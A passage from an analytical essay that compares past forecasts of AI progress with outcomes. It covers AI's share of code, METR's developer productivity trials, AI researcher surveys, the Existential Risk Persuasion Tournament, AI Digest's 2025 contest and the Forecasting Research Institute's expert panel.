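| Essentially all of the code at Anthropic | March 2026 | over 80% in May 2026 | probably at least +0.2 years |
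| 90% of all code | by September 2025 | 4% of GitHub commits from one tool in February 2026 | probably at least +0.4 years |

Amodei's 90% forecast was too early for code in general. If his account is right, it came true for Anthropic's own code on time or about a month late. If Anthropic's share was still below 90% in May, the miss was small in years but large for such a short forecast, with a proportional error of at least +1.3 measured against the six-month date. Either way, the share rose from a few per cent to over 80% in little more than a year, which is closer to what Amodei predicted than to what a sceptic would have predicted.

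Both statements come from a company that sells the tool, and outsiders can't check them. They also concern the amount of code, which is a poor guide to the amount of work. In a 2025 METR trial, developers produced 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take when they were allowed to use AI. If AI code at Anthropic were padded to the same extent, the 80% of lines written by AI would correspond to about 73% of the code people would have needed to write.

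Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if a line of code was worth as much as before, the coding tools must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. By his reasoning, that increase may have been only a little more than twofold, much smaller than the increase in code. He noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with his model.

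### The developers who thought AI had made them faster

METR's 2025 trial is the best test of forecasts about AI and programmers, because the forecasts came before the results and the researchers measured the outcome themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, well-known open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from their projects, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. They paid the developers $150 an hour and had most of the work recorded on screen.

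Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%. The researchers also gave 54 experts in machine learning and 34 in economics a detailed description of the experiment, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. The machine-learning experts predicted a cut of 38% and the economists 39%.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a statistical range of 2% to 39%, but all three forecasts fall well outside that range. The developers did not notice the slowdown, and estimated after the study that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

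The developers predicted fairly accurately which tasks would be long and which short, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would affect their work. That error helps to explain the result, because the rules let them ignore the AI whenever it seemed useless. A developer who knew when it would help could have avoided most of the loss.

The recordings and interviews suggest how the developers lost time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the AI tended to miss. In a separate early test, an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the project required.

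The experts' forecasts look reasonable given the studies available at the time. Two earlier experiments had found that AI shortened coding tasks by 56% and 21%, and the experts' answers fall almost exactly halfway between those figures. But both experiments used artificial tasks, and in the first, participants wrote a very basic web server from scratch. Forecasters who relied on such results made the same error as people who judged radiology by a test on one disease.

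None of these 88 experts had to keep a company's promise, although some worked at AI laboratories. They erred by a wide margin in the same direction as Amodei did about code in general, so salesmanship can't be the only reason people expect too much of AI too soon. However, sixteen developers are a small sample, and Becker and colleagues stress that the result may not apply to newer projects or to programmers who don't know the code well. They also expected the result to change as AI improved.

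### METR's later measurements

That change seems to have come quickly. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

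If the 18% is about right, AI was now saving the returning developers time, but less than the 24% that the original group had forecast for early 2025. The true effect could be larger, because the experiment had begun to lose the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR regards the results as only "very weak evidence" of the size of the speed-up.

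The refusals are a sign of displacement in one sense. These developers were still employed as programmers, but they used the established method, writing code unaided, less than before, and some would no longer do it even if paid.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than programmers without AI, which is what the experts had forecast in 2025.

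Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites May 2026 data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the output of engineering teams. Individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a company where AI writes most of the code. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

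In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures, estimating that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought. Another reason was that one person's speed-up differs from the whole company's, so the gap between 12 and 2, unlike the gap in the 2025 trial, doesn't measure how much the employees overestimated their own speed-up. METR's own figure is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

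METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Twenty months after Amodei's forecast, people at his own company were still choosing and directing the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon", but METR gave no date.

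## Do surveys of AI researchers err in one direction?

The direction of error differs between surveys. By mid-2023, researchers' 2016 forecasts had split about evenly between too early and too late, while every 2022 forecast that had an outcome by then was too late. Both sets come from a series of surveys in which hundreds of researchers answered the same fixed list of questions, so nobody could pick out the bad forecasts afterwards. But a small change in wording could move the answers by decades.

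### Who answered

Katja Grace's research project has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each time, it emailed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, in later rounds, in one leading journal.

| Survey | Where the invited researchers had published | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
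| May–June 2016 | Two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | The same two | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | The same two and four other venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | The same six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

The latest round of the AI Impacts survey came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake.

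Low response rates matter if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) checked for this kind of bias in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by comparing the 2016 respondents with a random sample of people who had ignored the invitation. The two groups differed little in seniority, citations, gender or country. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The survey therefore doesn't seem to have attracted mainly enthusiasts, but most of those who gave a date had not thought extensively about the question.

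Researchers at the leading AI companies see results before anyone else does, but Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents them because their companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this to take 74 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict a respondent's date. The same survey with a different mix of countries could therefore have produced a very different median.

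### From answers to a median year

The published median year depends on how Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and average the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. Grace and colleagues' type of curve can pass through any two points but not always through three. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such distortions nearly disappear when the curves are averaged, and Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves changed the overall result very little.

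Other choices affect the result more. Adamczewski merged the answers behind the 2023 survey's two published dates (2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation) and took the median curve instead of the average, which gave 2073. He isn't confident that the median is the better choice, and he prefers to report a range instead of a single year, with researchers giving full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

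### The 2016 forecasts: an even split

The surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. In June 2023 Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, compared the median forecasts with the years AI first achieved each milestone. He warns that these years are hard to determine and partly a matter of judgement.

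By Alexander's dates, sixteen of the 2016 forecasts had an outcome. He counts six that were too early and six that were too late, but his table lists seven that were too early by a year or more, six that were too late, and three that were correct to within half a year. By either count, the 2016 panel did not err mainly in one direction. The table below gives ten examples, with the 2022 panel's forecasts for the same tasks.

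| Milestone | Achieved | 2016 forecast | Signed error | 2022 forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 0 | 2027 | −8 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | mid-2020 | +0.5 | 2025 | −4 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | −5 | 2025 | −4 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | +1 | mid-2026 | −4.5 |
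| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | −4 | 2032 | −10 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | −4 | 2031 | −9 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 2025 | −2 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | not by June 2023 | mid-2021 | at least +1.5 | 2027 | not yet due |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | not by June 2023 | 2020 | at least +3 | 2024 | not yet due |
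| Beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft | not by June 2023 | 2020 | at least +3 | 2025 | not yet due |

The 2016 panel's forecasts were mostly too early for games and physical work and mostly too late for language and code. The early ones included StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry, as well as the forecast that by 2021 a program would beat novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes' practice. The split was even because these errors cancelled out. A list with more language tasks and fewer games would have made the same researchers look too late overall.

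Most of the errors were small compared with the panel's uncertainty. Respondents also gave the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of each milestone, and only one outcome fell outside that range. The panel had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2023, but AI had not done so.

### The 2022 forecasts: nine too late

Grace's team repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, with the same wording but mostly different people. Alexander found that AI had reached nine milestones before the 2022 panel's median dates and none after them, though none could yet have come late because the earliest median date was 2024. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance.

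His two gradings are not quite consistent. When he graded the 2016 panel, he judged that AI could show a filmed scene from a new angle by 2021 and transcribe speech as well as people by 2022. The 2022 table lists both as unachieved. If he had used the same dates, the score would have been eleven to nothing.

The 2022 panel predicted that AI would take years to reach three of the nine milestones, but AI had already reached them. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals, including a World Series champion, and the three judges whose rulings Alexander cites agreed that this met the poker milestone. The 2022 panel predicted 2027, a proportional error of −1.6. The error can't fall below −1 for an event that is still in the future when the prediction is made. The panel also expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and to write simple Python programs in 2025,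 four years after it had done both.

Respondents may have thought that a question about an achieved milestone must mean something harder. Grace's team had included the old milestones only to keep the surveys comparable, and a few people did answer zero years. But the panel did no better on milestones that were about to be met. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. The panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

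A single product caused all five of these errors, so finding nine errors in one direction and none in the other is weaker evidence of a general bias than it would be if all nine had separate causes.

The panel also predicted the order of events poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks the panel expected AI to master soonest and those it did master. The panel expected AI to master Angry Birds first.

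### Forecasts still open in 2023

By June 2023, five of the 2016 forecasts were already overdue: laundry, Angry Birds, StarCraft, the Atari novices and telephone banking. Those forecasts will remain too early, though their errors may grow. Twelve more have come due since, nine of them in 2026, including assembling any Lego set and running five kilometres faster than the best human runners. The even split was therefore provisional.

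The 2016 panel's forecasts for the remaining four milestones were well beyond 2026, and two of these concern mathematics. The panel expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051. It expected AI to produce theorems worthy of a leading mathematics journal in 2066, later than any other milestone on the list. If a program met both standards in 2026, the errors would be −25 and −40 years, much larger than any in the table.

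Both dates already look far too late. By 2022 the panel had moved its forecast for the Putnam 24 years earlier, to 2027, and its forecast for publishable theorems 29 years earlier, to 2037. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Grace and colleagues note in their paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Olympiad is for school students, so the medal doesn't meet either milestone, but it came 27 years before the original Putnam date. Even so, the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could produce a publishable theorem.

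The 2016 panel's forecast for truck driving may err in the other direction, by being too early. The panel expected machines to be able to do the job better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and the panels of 2022 and 2023 both gave later dates. The question was about feasibility, so the fact that people still drive nearly all trucks doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

### How wording moved the dates

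In all four rounds, researchers asked about every occupation gave much later dates than those asked about every task. The gap was already 77 years in 2016, when the median was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

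(The later paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2136 for occupations in 2016, a difference too small to matter here.)

Some of the gap may come from what respondents read just before the question. Those with the occupations version first gave dates for automating the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then had to name an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is so hard to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs. Only respondents with the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would tend to make their dates earlier.

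Alexander thinks the wording of the question could change the answers so much mainly because most respondents had no settled view. Many had spent their careers on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and had never needed to predict when everything would be automated, so they made up an answer on the spot.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half years and asked for the probabilities. A consistent forecaster would express the same beliefs either way. In 2023, when respondents had to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the median answer was 20 years away. Among those who had to name a probability, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, according to Adamczewski's tables. Nobody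 knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues combine them.

This second effect can change whether a forecast counts as too early or too late. Alexander mentions that when the 2016 survey asked about sorting images into classes, the half of the panel who named a year chose 2020, while the half who named a probability gave it 50% by 2026. AI did it in 2021, so the first half was a year too early and the second was five years too late.

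The school essay is the best-known success of the 2016 survey, because Alexander gave the median forecast as 2023, which was exactly right. But Grace and colleagues published 2026, which would make the forecast three years too late. Their dates are also later than his for translation (2024 instead of 2023) and for a best-selling book (2049 instead of 2046). The dates probably differ because Alexander used only the answers from people who named a year, whereas the published dates combine both halves of the panel. If he had graded the published dates throughout, he would probably have found that the 2016 forecasts tended to be too late.

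### Dates that recede

The 2022 panel looks much worse than the 2016 panel partly because it gave later dates for the same events. Its forecasts were later for 27 of the 32 milestones, and the median change was three years. Grace and colleagues, using their own method, also found later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared.

Alexander connects this to Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is a comfortable answer because it is soon enough to interest the audience but late enough that nobody will ask which current research will lead there, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check. If people choose 30 years because it sounds reasonable, they will give the same answer whenever they are asked.

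On that account, a milestone forecast should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. If respondents had a fixed calendar date in mind, it should not have moved at all. The actual change was three years, halfway between the two. The answers also suggest that respondents thought in round numbers of years. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians fell exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 22 of them fell exactly five or ten years ahead.

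A receding date is not always a mistake, however. Suppose a forecaster thinks a robot has an 11% chance of mastering laundry in any given year. It then has about a 50% chance of doing so within six years, so her median is six years away. If six years pass without success and she still thinks the yearly chance is 11%, her median is again six years away, which follows Platt's law even though her reasoning is correct. Later dates for laundry and Angry Birds could therefore be a sensible response to six years without success.

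That defence can't explain later dates for things that had already happened or were about to. The forecast had moved later for eight of the nine milestones on which the 2022 panel was too late. The date for poker had moved back eight years, more than Platt's law would predict, even though a program had won in the meantime. Respondents were also aware that the field was speeding up. In 2022, 56% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 18% said the opposite.

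### The year the dates moved forward

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Under Platt's law it would have moved one year later, but it moved 13 years earlier in little over a year. The addition of four new venues doesn't explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. ChatGPT was released between the surveys and very likely influenced the answers.

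The 30-year rule never described these surveys very well. It would have given 2046, 2052, 2053 and 2054 in the four rounds, whereas the researchers gave 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042. The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18. The idea behind the rule, that people pick a wait that sounds reasonable, may still hold if ChatGPT changed what sounds reasonable.

Forecasts for the narrower milestones changed much less. Of the 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year. The near dates had less room to move, but respondents brought the most distant event forward by 13 years while barely changing the dates for most of the steps towards it.

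Neither the 2016 nor the 2024 forecast can be checked until the event happens, but if the 2024 panel is right about 2042, the 2016 panel was 19 years too late on its main question. Every revision so far has moved the date earlier. This is weak evidence that the older forecasts were too late, because forecasters who had already allowed for likely progress should revise in both directions as news arrives. However, there have been only three revisions, of which the first was of a single year and the other two both followed ChatGPT.

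## Did forecasting contests with checked answers do better?

Contests have not eliminated the errors. In the 2022 tournament described below, participants gave low probabilities to the AI results that followed, and progress has already outpaced several forecasts by a panel that began in 2025. Respondents to a one-year contest about 2025 predicted benchmark results much more accurately, but most of them followed AI closely and expected it to advance fast.

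### Questions that somebody can check

Nobody can yet check a researcher's survey forecast that machines will do every task by 2047. Contest organisers mostly ask questions they can settle within a few years. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes such questions as specific, time-bound and clearly verifiable. One example would be whether an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

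Participants answer with a probability, and the organisers score it once they know the outcome. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.25 if she says 10% to sound more certain.

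For many contest questions, forecasters predict what score AI will reach by a given date rather than when it will reach a given score. Their forecasts can still be classed as too early or too late. For example, if a panel expects systems to score 30% by December and they do so in June, the forecast was too late.

Some events are hard to turn into questions with checkable answers. The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, so they asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Anyone will be able to check the answer, but it will only establish Bostrom's opinion. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of his doing so, and specialists 9%.

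### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions.

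Four of the outcomes concerned AI's performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
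| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems scored higher on all three benchmarks than participants had expected. Both groups' Olympiad forecasts were also too late, because giving an event an 8.6% chance of happening by a certain date implies a median date later than that. If each group's figure were a single forecast, the Brier scores on the Olympiad question, where lower is better, would be 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

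Progress in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, raised scores on all these tests, so the result is closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release.

An earlier exercise had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that both groups underestimated progress on MATH and other benchmarks, and had considered scores as high as the actual results very unlikely. MATH was also in the 2022 tournament, so the two exercises partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

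The researchers who answered Grace's survey that summer were also too late on every milestone that had an outcome by mid-2023. The tournament's forecasters made the same mistake despite rewards for accuracy, precise questions and months of argument with other participants.

Group forecasts are generally better than this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarises an October 2026 analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased.

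### Hydrogen, carbon capture and two simple rules

The tournament's forecasters expected some new technologies to advance sooner than they did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

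The domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their advantage on AI may partly reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own subject. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

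The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

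The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores rose quickly, so on those questions the no-change rule would have been even further off than the participants were. The trend rule is a more serious rival, as it was for Go in 2012, but the comparison combines all subjects, so it doesn't show how well that rule worked for AI alone.

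### One year ahead

In a more encouraging contest, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, worked with AI Digest and another forecasting group to analyse the 421 respondents' answers. Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Direction |
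|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost exact |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too early |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too late |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too late |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | almost exact |

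The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks and missed badly only on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but the table shows a larger error because the result was corrected upwards from 66.3% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis.

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled out. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The median answer before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, which means people expected progress too late. The announcement pushed later answers slightly too early, with a median about 10% above the result.

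Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts gave two main reasons for caution. They thought the puzzles were hard, though they didn't work out what the existing trend implied, and they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected very high scores because companies trained their models specifically for that benchmark.

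Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 86 to 87% of the ranges contained it, so these respondents were slightly underconfident. For Cybench, 70% did. Fewer than half the respondents gave ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

### Revenue and public concern

Respondents' largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is roughly what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

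The organisers contributed to the error by supplying an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents were also overconfident, since only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the result.

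But they overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

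### Who answered matters

The AI Digest respondents were a different kind of group, so their forecasts are not good evidence that forecasters had learned from 2022. Most came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, and most of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had put that in 2042. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

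People who expect fast progress will do well in a year of fast progress, whether or not they understand it. Epoch AI tested a version of this explanation by dividing respondents according to when they expected machines to do every task. Those who said after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who said 2030 or earlier, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Expecting such machines soon therefore doesn't explain the respondents' accuracy. But all the respondents had chosen to follow AI, so the test can't show how sceptics would have done.

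The respondents also had an easier task than the 2022 participants. They forecast one year ahead rather than up to three, and they knew about ChatGPT. Most also knew about o3.

### Forecasts that events have already overtaken

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions about AI every month or so. Its members are leading computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies, policy researchers and superforecasters. The public answers the same questions for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

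Many questions ask about the end of 2026 or later, but a best score can only rise, so some forecasts are already known to be too late. The clearest case is the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The signed error on the 2030 forecast is about −5 years, and the proportional error is about −1, the lower limit.

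The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The set contained only 15, according to a comment below the institute's article, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but no single model had solved more than one. Later results make luck an unlikely explanation, although a few lucky solutions could have made the forecast look wrong. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

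*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares other panel forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had been more accurate about the same benchmark, although they answered months earlier and so had less information. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, because the AI Digest respondents had OpenAI's own score of about 25% for o3, which Epoch AI's tests later put nearer 19%.

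AI progress nearly overtook another forecast while the panel was still answering. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

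In the same survey, superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected a time horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact on society by about twice as much as experts had. The institute can't grade either group's impact forecasts until 2040, but the superforecasters at least seem to have responded to their earlier forecasts being too late.

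The largest error may be in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them in September 2026, but confirming it could take years. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. If mathematicians accept the proof, the median answer in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, about 2054, will have been some 28 years too late.

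Todd concludes that almost everybody underestimated AI except the heads of the AI companies, who were somewhat too early. His conclusion warrants some caution, because he has argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the panel recorded its forecasts before the results were known, and the institute itself reported the misses on LiveCodeBench Pro and the near-miss on time horizons.

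### Scores, sales and jobs

All the benchmark questions concern capability. RE-Bench, for example, consists of seven machine-learning problems with quick, clear feedback. Epoch AI points out that real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a system that beats experts on the benchmark can't necessarily replace them at work.

Deployment has also run ahead of the forecasts. According to Todd, most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers are paying for AI, but the revenue figures don't measure whether they employ fewer people as a result.

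Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd writes that there hasn't been one. The same people expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but so far they have been right about the economy as a whole. Someone who knew the 2026 benchmark scores in advance and assumed that jobs would disappear at the same pace would have predicted job losses too early.

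Displacement is also hard to settle with a contest question. The panel forecast what share of new employees at the 15 top technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected the share, which was 15% in 2019 and 2023, to stay near its present 7% until 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that some panellists attributed the low figure to AI and others to the wider economy. The institute will be able to check the percentage but won't be able to tell from it what the cause was.

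Human forecasters are now among the established methods that machine learning may overtake. The institute's own analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and the only people in the top five came third and fourth. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that it is best to use superforecasters and AI together, much as Langlotz had argued for radiologists.

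## Could the pattern come from which forecasts are remembered and how they are graded?

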